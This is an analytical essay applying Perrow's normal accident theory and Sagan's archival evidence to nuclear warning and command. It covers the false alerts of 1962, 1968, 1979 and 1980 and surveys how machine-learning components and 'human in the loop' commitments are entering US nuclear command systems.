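# Interactive Complexity and Tight Coupling from AI in Nuclear Command Systems

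## Perrow's two variables and the nuclear warning chain

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of satellites, radars, computers, command posts and radio links through which a government detects a nuclear attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to the people who would launch its weapons. The United States is modernizing its system, most of which dates from the Cold War, and its commanders want the new version to include learned components, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Sociologists have argued since the 1980s over whether any organization can run technology this hazardous without an eventual disaster. Charles Perrow, who began the argument, held that some systems will occasionally fail badly however well people run them, because of how their parts fit together. The question for nuclear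 forces is whether adding learned components makes warning and command more prone to unforeseen accidents.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's theory, set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999), rests on two variables. Interactive complexity is the degree to which a system's parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, unexpected or not visible to operators. Tight coupling is the degree to which processes follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little room for delay, substitution or recovery.

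In a linear interaction, each part affects the next in the sequence that the designers intended. Perrow also calls an interaction linear if it falls outside that sequence but is easy to see, as when a crane's cable snaps above a boiler and the operator knows what will happen next. Complex interactions occur between parts that nobody meant to connect. Perrow's example is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, and leaked through the seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. For several minutes, no one aboard could have known about this unintended link between the cargo and the engines.

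Complexity in Perrow's sense has little to do with sophistication. He classes F-16 manufacturing as linear and a university as complex. Complexity is also a matter of degree, since most interactions in any system are linear, even in a nuclear reactor. Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, lists eight indicators of complexity, each with its opposite.

| Complex interactions | Linear interactions |
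|---|---|
| Parts close together | Parts spread apart |
| Common-mode connections (several parts depend on one) | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Multiple controls that interact | Separate, single-purpose controls |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
| Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding |

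Common-mode connections can lead to common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several supposedly separate components fail. Engineers usually guard against failure by adding backups. Perrow, drawing on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, observed that backups also make a design more complex and so can cause the failures they are meant to prevent.

Coupling has six indicators.

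| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| Processing cannot wait | Delays are possible |
| Steps come in a fixed order | The order can change |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Alternative methods exist |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Slack is available |
| Buffers and backups exist only by design | Buffers and backups also turn up by luck |
| Substitutes are few and designed in | Substitutes also turn up by luck |

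Slack means spare time, resources or discretion that lets people stop or correct a failure before it spreads. Loosely coupled systems have slack that nobody planned, but in a tightly coupled system someone must plan it in advance.

The two variables give four combinations. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, because faults at different points do not interact unexpectedly and operators can stop the line. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, because engineers can understand why it is failing and still be unable to hold back the water. A university is complex and loosely coupled. It has many unexpected interactions, but someone can cover for an absent teacher, and a dean can retract a bad decision. A nuclear power plant is complex and tightly coupled. Perrow puts military early warning in the same group, along with nuclear weapons accidents, aircraft, chemical plants and space missions.

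Perrow made these placements by judgement rather than measurement, and they are not permanent. Air traffic control was once more tightly coupled than it is now. Rules on separation and narrower flight lanes loosened it, so a controller's mistake no longer leads to a collision as quickly. Jet engines are more linear than piston engines. New technology can therefore move a system in either direction on his chart, and nothing in the theory implies that a learned component must make nuclear warning more complex and tightly coupled.

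Some safety researchers doubt that the two variables are separate. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define tight coupling as strong interdependence, where a change in one part quickly alters others, and infer that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. Perrow's earlier article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), treats "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as near synonyms. The dam is a good reason to keep the variables separate, because its failure is easy to understand but leaves people no time to recover. A lack of time also needs a different remedy from a lack of understanding.

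### Normal accidents and component failures

Perrow calls an accident "normal" when several failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. He means that such accidents are inherent in the system, not that they are frequent, and he notes that dying is also normal although each of us does it only once. According to normal accident theory, systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have such accidents. Component-failure accidents are far more common but much less interesting to the theorist. In these, a part breaks or a designer or operator makes a mistake, which leads to damage in a way that people understand and could have prevented.

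Perrow's model case was Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where four failures happened at once on 28 March 1979. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. According to Perrow, the operators could easily have handled any one alone, but together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. Pressure rose in one vessel while it fell in the reactor core, and the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water. Over half the core melted. Babcock and Wilcox, which had built the reactor, blamed the operators for mishandling a single failed valve. Perrow replied that the company's own experts at the site had found the event incomprehensible.

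Perrow used the term "normal accident" narrowly. He examined the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Exxon Valdez* disasters and concluded that none of them qualified, because in each case people had made large and avoidable mistakes. The same distinction applies to learned components. If a model mistakes a forest fire for a missile launch, and this alone sets off an alarm, that is a component failure, which better testing might prevent. Normal accident theory concerns a harder case, in which the model behaves much as its makers expected, but its output combines with a faulty circuit, an exercise in progress and a tired officer to produce a failure that no test covered.

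### Central control or local discretion

Perrow's two variables require opposite kinds of control. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads too fast for consultation, the steps come in a fixed order, and only people at the top of the organization can see the whole system. Operators therefore need to follow orders or the manual at once. In an interactively complex system, small failures combine in ways that people at the top cannot make out from a distance. Only the people beside the equipment might understand these failures, and they need the freedom to stop, look and depart from the manual.

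A system with only one of the properties can be organized around it, with central control for a tightly coupled dam or autonomous departments for an interactively complex university. A system with both properties needs both central control and local autonomy, but managers cannot easily train a crew to obey instantly while also encouraging it to disregard instructions that look wrong. Perrow wrote in *Normal Accidents* that he and others who had worked on the problem "could not find a way to have both". In a later encyclopedia entry he was a little less definite, calling the combination difficult and perhaps impossible. He added that risky systems usually err towards centralization, which designers and managers tend to prefer anyway.

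High-reliability theory, the main rival view, holds that culture, training, redundancy and learning allow some organizations to run hazardous technology with very few serious failures. According to *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on accidents with military software, the theory's proponents believe that a flexible organization can shift authority up or down as the situation requires.

Centralization in nuclear command is a political requirement as well as an engineering preference. Only the president can authorize the use of American nuclear weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes two principles of this command system. Positive control means that the weapons can always be used as ordered, and negative control means that they can never be used without the president's explicit authorization. Yet the person best placed to notice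 that a warning looks odd probably works several levels below the president.

### From sensor to launch crew

The nuclear warning and command chain runs from sensors, through assessment and a decision by leaders, to the crews who would launch the weapons. In the United States it has six steps.

The warning chain begins with sensors. Satellites have watched for the heat of rocket motors since 1970. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the polar routes that land-based missiles would take, while others on Cape Cod and in California watch for missiles from submarines. These sensors convert infrared light and radio echoes into a stream of measurements.

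Ground processing turns the measurements into reports of events, such as a launch from a particular place on a particular course. It also has to discard many signals. Perrow mentions flocks of birds, space launches, and atmospheric disturbances whose infrared signature resembles a missile's. The US Space Force is overhauling the ground systems for its next generation of warning satellites under a programme called FORGE, which Hays expects to improve how data is merged.

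The processed reports go to officers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada. They judge whether an attack is under way and of what kind, and pass that judgement on. A separate command is responsible for carrying out the response. This was Strategic Air Command during the Cold War and is now US Strategic Command. Hays explains the division as a way to reduce the risk of an automatic or accidental launch. In Perrow's terms, it deliberately loosens the coupling between assessment and response.

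The next step is a conference with the president. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon gives the president and the secretary of defense access to the warning picture, the state of the forces and the communication links. The president receives an assessment and a set of options, then makes a decision. One option is launch under attack, which means firing missiles after an attack is detected and before it lands. This option creates much of the pressure on the earlier steps because it leaves only a few minutes to act. If the president were willing to wait for the first explosions, the warning system could take more time and require stronger evidence.

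If the president orders a launch, a command centre converts the decision into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted order with codes that prove where it came from. The message travels by several routes, including satellites, radio links to aircraft and low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Airborne command posts can take over if an attack destroys those on the ground.

The crews of missile launch centres, submarines and bombers carry out the last step. They receive the order, check its codes to confirm that it is authentic, and execute it, but they have no comparable way to confirm that the warning behind it was true.

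The chain closely fits Perrow's indicators of tight coupling because its steps come in one order, a single person can authorize the outcome, and any backup has to exist in advance. Its complexity is harder to show because the chain is a straight line on paper, but everyone after the first step works from indirect information rather than observing a missile. Hays points out that many critical sites cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs, so one event could degrade several at once. He adds that connecting old analogue equipment to new digital parts creates weak points where they meet. He also warns that the layers of fail-safes, authentication steps and automated signals can themselves raise the risk of a mistaken launch in a crisis, much as Hagen found in reactors.

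### Two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology is an especially important protection against false warnings in the chain. It means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and ground radar. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may look like a rocket flame to an infrared sensor but returns no radar echo, and a fault inside a radar produces no heat for the satellites to detect. Both would report the same attack by mistake only if two unrelated things went wrong at about the same time. According to Hays, after false warnings of Soviet attack in 1979 and 1980, the Defense Department issued guidance asking for two independent sources that use "different physical principles". The phrase "dual phenomenology" itself appears in no unclassified government document.

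Past near misses show the value of a second sensor. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four false alarms in American, Soviet or Russian warning systems. In three of them, the decision not to respond came when satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. In the fourth, the satellites caused the false alarm by registering reflected sunlight as the flames of a handful of missiles.

Confirmation takes time, because a missile has to climb into a radar's field of view before the radar can detect it. Physics makes only the sensors independent of each other. Once both streams of data enter the same computers, or reach the same officers through the same display, a fault there could affect both.

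### What makes a component "learned"

A programmer writing conventional warning software might write a rule that reports a launch whenever a heat source exceeds a certain brightness and moves in a certain way. Another engineer can read that rule, dispute it and work out which inputs would make it fail. A learned component would instead be trained on thousands of labeled recordings of launches, fires, sun glints and equipment faults. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. The resulting rule may well be more accurate than the programmer's, but nobody wrote it down, and engineers cannot simply read it off the numbers. The recordings also cannot include a real nuclear missile attack on the United States, because there has never been one, so developers have to use tests and simulations instead.

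On Perrow's list this counts as limited understanding of the process, which tends to make a system more complex. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, and an officer who does this no longer provides the discretion that the chain relies on for slack. But a model that detects a failing sensor early, or sorts a confusing set of reports faster than a person could, might give that officer more understanding and more time. Much depends on where in the chain the software is used, because people may have days to discover an error in a maintenance schedule but only minutes to discover one in an attack assessment.

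## Sagan's evidence from nuclear operations and false alerts

Perrow relied on judgement when he classed military early warning as a complex, tightly coupled system. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, tested the theory on the organizations that ran American nuclear forces. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) draws on formerly classified records of bombers, missiles and warning centres.

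### A test on a favourable record

US nuclear operations were a hard test for Perrow's theory because their record seemed to favor its rival, high-reliability theory. No US nuclear weapon had produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and no false warning had led to a launch. Princeton University Press, Sagan's publisher, describes an "apparently excellent safety record" that had persuaded scholars and officials to trust nuclear arsenals as a secure deterrent. The military also had most of what high-reliability theorists recommend, including leaders who understood the stakes, money for backups, constant training and strict discipline.

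Perrow's normal accident theory and high-reliability theory both predict that disasters will be rare, so Sagan could not test them by counting disasters. Perrow expects disasters to be rare because several failures have to coincide, while high-reliability theorists expect good organizations to prevent them. Sagan therefore derived predictions from each theory about what the records should show even when no disaster occurred. If high-reliability theory is right, leaders put safety first, backups make the system safer, well-trained crews handle surprises, and the organization learns from its mistakes. If normal accident theory is right, safety competes with other goals, backups create new hazards, training cannot prepare crews for situations nobody has imagined, and people hide or misread their errors. According to *The Limits of Safety*, Purcell's (2004) review of the book, Sagan tested both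 theories on the Cuban missile crisis, the NORAD warning system and the crash of a bomber at Thule in Greenland. He used later events, such as the nuclear alert of 1973, to check whether commands had learned from earlier mistakes.

Perrow's two variables describe how the parts of a system fit together. Sagan added to this theory by paying more attention to the people who run the system and what they want. A bomber command wants its aircraft ready to fly, a budget office wants to save money, and an officer wants a clean record. These interests conflict with one another and sometimes with safety. They also affect how people explain failures. A commander who blames a careless technician or a cheap part can end the investigation there, but one who blames the system's design may be held responsible for it. People with something to lose therefore tend to write the records of near misses, which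 are events that could have led to disaster but did not.

A researcher who searches archives for close calls, as Sagan did, will find some, but their number does not show how likely any of them was to end in war. Case studies can still show whether failures combined in the way Perrow described, and what stopped them.

### Moorestown, October 1962

In October 1962, the main American warning radars faced north towards the Soviet Union, but the missiles that worried Washington were in Cuba. The Air Force hurriedly turned three existing radars in Moorestown, New Jersey, Thomasville, Alabama, and Laredo, Texas, into a southern warning line.

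Sagan reports that shortly before nine on the morning of 28 October, the Moorestown operators told NORAD that a missile had been launched from Cuba and was expected to hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD passed on the alarm, but nothing exploded at the predicted time. The operators then worked out that a satellite had risen over the horizon while they were running a test tape that simulated a missile from Cuba. They had mistaken the combination for a real launch.

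The operators might have avoided the error on an ordinary day. The other radars with overlapping coverage were not working, so the operators could not use them to check the warning. The station normally received advance notice of passing satellites, but the facility that supplied it had been busy with other work since the crisis began. The crisis had therefore removed a protection against false warnings when they were especially dangerous.

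Having time to wait kept the alarm from spreading. NORAD could wait for a single missile to land because one explosion in Florida would not have destroyed its ability to respond, but it could not have waited so calmly for a mass attack.

### Thule, January 1968

Thule, in north-west Greenland, had one of the three polar warning radars. If contact failed, commanders in the United States could not easily tell a broken cable from a Soviet strike. Strategic Air Command therefore kept a B-52 bomber circling nearby, whose crew could report whether the base was still there. The bomber carried four thermonuclear weapons because it was also part of the airborne alert force.

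Keeping a bomber near the Thule base had some merit. In November 1961, Strategic Air Command lost its links to NORAD and to the warning radars at the same moment, which looked like an attack. The bomber's crew confirmed that the base was intact. The supposedly separate lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

On 21 January 1968 the monitoring aircraft itself caught fire when hot air from a heating vent ignited foam cushions that a crew member had stowed nearby. The crew could not put out the fire, and smoke filled the cabin. Six of the seven men survived after abandoning the aircraft, which flew on and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice. The bombs' design prevented a nuclear explosion, and the radar kept working.

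Sagan was most interested in what would have happened if the bomber had hit the radar site, or if one of its weapons had produced a nuclear explosion. NORAD would have lost the radar's signal, sensors for detecting nuclear flashes would have reported an explosion at Thule, and the bomber would not have answered its radio. Every source would have indicated a Soviet attack on the warning system, including the bomber, which Strategic Air Command had added to rule out a false alarm. Sagan found no sign in the records that the planners of the flights had considered this possibility.

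The case for calling Thule a near miss of war depends on a nuclear explosion, which was unlikely. But the bomber that served as a check on the radar also endangered it, which is the kind of link between parts that Perrow had in mind.

### The test data of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, the displays at NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass attack, with over 200 missiles on their way from submarines. NORAD's computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. A test scenario had entered the live warning display by accident, according to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House papers that contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter. The duty staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false.

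The warning system had three levels of conference. Duty officers dealt with odd signals in a missile display conference, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. The Pentagon went as far as the threat assessment conference. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force.

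Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon recognised the alarm as false because they also received data directly from sensors, bypassing NORAD's computers. Within a minute they saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. According to Brown, the whole assessment took less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's judgement that there was no attack.

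Accounts disagree more seriously about the cause. Newspapers reported that a technician had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow crossed into the regular warning display. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Smith's later Space Force article, *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, gives a simpler and more dramatic account in which testers ran the simulation on the operational system when they should have used a backup, command centres notified the president, and Soviet forces raised their own alert.

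The declassified papers contradict at least part of Smith's story. Carter wrote on Brown's report that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a volume of official records. The president's deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, complained that nobody could work out from the report what had happened. A famous detail is also doubtful, because Robert Gates, later defense secretary, may have merged two alarms. He wrote that the military aide William Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three that morning with news of 2,200 missiles. But Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, records a call to himself at 4 a.m. on 3 October, when a West Coast radar falsely reported a submarine missile heading for the sea off Oregon.

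The unplanned link is easier to identify than the fault. NORAD was testing software on the same machines it used to warn of attack. Its officers had seen the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but their superiors refused for lack of funds. This is good evidence for Sagan's addition to Perrow, since people inside the organization recognized the hazard and were overruled on budget grounds.

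### The faulty chip of June 1980

The cause of the following summer's alarms is better documented. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts so they could check that their lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of attacking missiles. In *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the false alarms to a chip in the device that prepared the messages. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, at random and differently for each command post, so the routine messages looked like warnings of an attack.

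NORAD was badly placed to notice the false missiles because its own display received data by another route and never showed them. Its staff also could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

The first sign came on 28 May 1980, when a report of 2,020 missiles appeared at Strategic Air Command for six seconds. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, says that the only response was to begin a technical investigation. Then at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. The command's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The officers still ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines, because waiting for certainty could have left the aircraft on the ground during a real attack. The screen cleared and then filled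 again, this time with 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's display also began to show missiles, and it soon showed 220 of them as having already landed.

By this time everyone involved thought the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident and ensure every command post knew there was no attack. But under standing procedures, the conference required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare to fly. It took off even though NORAD's commander had by then confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours. According to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the president's emergency aircraft had also taxied into position, but officers held it there. The Atlantic Command also mistakenly reported signs of missiles, according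 to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). Strategic Air Command ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

Three days later, engineers restored the computers to the same configuration to look for the fault, and the alarm recurred. A software check added after the first incident failed to catch it. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the crews started their engines again. This second alert lasted 17 minutes.

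Public accounts soon focused entirely on the 46-cent chip. It was probably at fault, though Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to reproduce the failure in tests. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, put more emphasis on the software, which made too few checks on outgoing warnings. The chip's failure could alert the bomber force because nobody had arranged to compare the warnings NORAD sent with the information it had.

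### Which cases fit Perrow's definition

Perrow calls a failure an "accident" only if it damages a whole subsystem or more, and calls smaller failures "incidents". By that definition, only the Thule crash was an accident, but the three false warnings can still be judged by how their failures combined. The ratings below are also judgements, made by applying his indicators to each case.

| Case | Interactive complexity | Tight coupling | Kind of failure |
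|---|---|---|---|
| Moorestown, 1962 | High: a test, a satellite and missing cross-checks combined | Moderate: minutes to impact, but time to wait for it | Fits Perrow's definition, without the damage |
| Thule, 1968 | Low in the fire; high in the link between bomber and radar | High: the crew could not stop the fire | Component failure, with a possible normal accident behind it |
| NORAD test data, 1979 | High: nobody could explain how the data crossed over | High for fighters and command aircraft; looser for nuclear forces | Probably fits, but the cause is uncertain |
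| NORAD chip, 1980 | Moderate: one fault spread through a hidden link | High for bomber crews; looser for any decision to attack | Component failure that redundancy caught |

Moorestown is the clearest example of a normal accident. Several things went wrong together, none of which would have been alarming alone, and the operators could not make sense of the result until it was over. The actual crash at Thule was an ordinary component failure, because a fire that starts in cushions near a heater is easy to understand and prevent. The accident that Sagan imagined at Thule would have been a normal accident.

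The 1979 case is harder to classify because Perrow's definition depends on the causes, which nobody established. It was an operator's error in a badly arranged system if a technician sent test data to the wrong place, but close to Perrow's ideal case if the software and equipment interacted in a way investigators never found. A four-month investigation failed to reproduce the event, which makes the second explanation more likely, though far from certain.

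Sagan also treated the 1980 alarms as normal accidents, but this reading seems too favorable to the theory. GAO judged that the failures of both years were preventable, and Perrow did not apply the label to disasters that resulted from large, avoidable mistakes. The 1980 alarms began with one broken part and a poor message format. They do support Sagan's narrower claim that safety devices can cause the failures they are supposed to prevent, because the false warnings were sent in messages meant to keep the system reliable. An aircraft also took off because of the conference while officers were trying to close the incident, which was an unplanned but harmless interaction.

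### Whether the system worked

Officials found these events reassuring. Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system had corrected its errors before they could spread dangerously, and that human judgement had been able to override the computers. Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980, because people recognized the machines' mistake and prevented any irrevocable step. They regarded starting the bombers' engines as a sensible precaution, since an attack would have required many further decisions. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, added that bombers had routinely flown with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s, so the June precautions fell far short of what had once been normal.

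The figures support this reading and are roughly what a high-reliability theorist would hope to find. According to Hart and Goldwater, duty officers held 147 conferences from January 1979 to June 1980 on signals of a possible threat to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference, which no one had ever called. The officers were evidently good at rejecting false signals, and each stage passed on very few.

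Sagan accepted that people had stopped the alarms, but he denied that this made the system safe. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, tense officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse if a Soviet missile test had taken place during one of the alarms, or if the two countries had been in a serious crisis. The missile test scenario is plausible. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and the apparent course of one was unusual enough to cause a threat assessment conference. If that exercise had coincided with the false display, officers could not have dismissed the display on the grounds that the sensors had detected no missiles.

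Precautions can also carry risks that depend on how another country reacts. In 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and do the same, setting off a chain reaction. A US defense official said he hoped the Soviet system had similar safeguards but could not promise that it did. Brown's defense of the precautions as routine and reversible does not fully address this risk, because Soviet officers would have had to recognize that they were.

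Officials were less confident in private than their conclusions suggest. Brown wrote to Carter on 7 June 1980 that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation very serious. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts after officers had decided that the data were false, and wondered whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began during the confusion. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". This judgement is stronger than the senators' and closer to Sagan's, but it includes no measure of how close the forces came to reacting.

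It matters how far the safe endings were due to design. In June 1980, the duty officers had three reasons to doubt the warning: their sensors had detected nothing, the numbers on the screen followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Engineers had made the first check possible by giving the command posts direct lines from some of the sensors. The other two reasons came from the way the chip happened to fail. If a fault had sent every command post the same believable attack data, the officers would have had only the first reason for doubt.

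## Where AI is entering nuclear warning and command

Automation in nuclear warning predates the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Hays traces it to the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defense network used large computers to process radar data, and to the warning satellites of the 1970s, whose software distinguished missile plumes from the background. People still interpret the results. Machine-learning components could take over or assist some of this work, but most publicly known American projects are prototypes, research or plans. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

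Publicly known work had reached these stages by late 2026:

| Function | Work | Country | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile tracking | Software to reject false tracks | United States | In development (2024) |
| Missile tracking | Telling trajectories apart in clutter, for missile defense | United States | Tested |
| Data fusion | Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data | United States | Planned (September 2026) |
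| Data fusion | Network joining the data of conventional forces | China | Under construction |
| Decision support | Modelling an adversary's reactions in a nuclear crisis | United States | Proposed |
| Strike planning | Revising nuclear plans and assessing surviving forces | United States | Proposed |
| Strike planning | Intelligence analysis and planning for conventional strikes | United States | In use |
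| Communications routing | Sending messages around jamming or damage | United States | Proposed |
| Cyber defense | Autonomous agents to protect critical military networks | United States | Funded research |
| Cyber defense | AI in the security of NC3 itself | United States | Under way, extent secret |
| Maintenance | One interface for Minuteman III missile data | United States | Sought (August 2026) |

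Public sources give little comparable detail for Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

### Inside the chain

Several of these projects are meant to reduce false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators can concentrate on credible threats. In November 2026 Agahi still described the benefits as conditional on the software's success. She also mentions two uses that remain suggestions: comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and monitoring sensor readings for signs of a fault. Monitoring the sensors alone would not have detected the faulty chip of June 1980, which was in NORAD's message equipment.

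Data fusion combines reports from several sources into one picture. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, wants software for this step that finds connections human analysts might miss between satellite, radar and intelligence data.

Decision-support software helps people weigh options without choosing for them. Hays describes tools that would model how a crisis might escalate, simulate an adversary's response to an American move, and estimate which forces had survived a first strike. He places opaque models that drive launch decisions in his highest risk category and reports that most analysts oppose giving AI any part in automating launch authority.

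Hays suggests that AI could detect jamming or a cyberattack on communications and reroute messages faster than a person could. He also warns that the rerouting software might leave a key official out of the circuit, shifting authority to someone else without anyone deciding to.

Cyber defense is the one area where outside analysts report continuing AI work on NC3 itself. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) mention it as an exception to their general finding that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is mainly interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They do not name the cyber systems involved, and a government has good reason not to describe how it defends a nuclear network.

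According to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*, the US Air Force keeps data on its Minuteman III land-based missiles in about 60 disconnected systems. It wants a single AI interface to help maintain the missiles long past their planned retirement.

### The official limits

In November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp regard China's public agreement as a valuable first step. Retired Air Force general Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the agreement is nonbinding.

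Britain, France and the United States had already made a broader promise in a 2022 United Nations working paper. They said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The paper did not mention AI. Shanahan found similar language in the original draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

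Congress stated as policy in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It named three of these safeguards: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that he supported adopting AI in nuclear systems, but he promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. He said his command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and he saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture".

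Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has kept to this course. In August 2026 he told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was modernizing NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems while maintaining its deterrent, Salem reported in *STRATCOM*. Governments have made less progress on international commitments. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons but have made no formal commitment to renounce one. New START, the main treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Three months later, the review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty failed to agree on an outcome document.

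### What "human in the loop" covers

The American and Chinese texts protect different parts of the chain.

| Text | What humans must control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, assessment, advice and planning |
| Section 1638 | Carrying out the president's decision, with safeguards on weapons and messages | Most of what happens before the decision |
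| Cotton's testimony | All actions critical to informing or executing the decision | Which actions are critical, and what the human must be able to check |

Section 1638 applies most strongly after the president has decided. Its general reference to "nuclear safeguards" might extend to warning, but none of the three safeguards it names concerns the accuracy of the information the president receives.

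Cotton's wording also covers earlier steps, because sensors and assessments plainly inform the president. But it is hard to decide what counts as being in the loop. Suppose software merges the sensor data and discards tracks it classifies as false, and an officer then studies the display and passes on an assessment. The officer has taken part at the required point and can question anything on the screen, but not a track that never appeared there. Cotton did not say whether discarding a track is a critical action.

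In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI-produced assessments, or if events move so fast that leaders need AI to keep up.

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, from nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), the means of exercising it. Most official promises about AI concern NC2, while most known projects concern NC3. A government could therefore keep the Biden–Xi promise to the letter and still put learned components throughout its warning system.

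### Conventional networks that feed nuclear decisions

AI can also affect a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and Shanahan argues that this count omits many conventional sensors, networks and intelligence systems that feed into them or could. He considers the use of AI in these other systems "all but certain".

The Pentagon's strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) aims to link sensors, commanders and weapons across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the strategy's three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is central to the second, where it organizes and analyzes incoming information so commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3.

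It is harder to tell how far this integration has gone. In 2025, congressional auditors recommended that the department create a framework to guide its investments in the network and measure progress. Hays says the program focuses on conventional operations and notes that the Air Force's contribution, the Advanced Battle Management System, has no formal place in nuclear operations.

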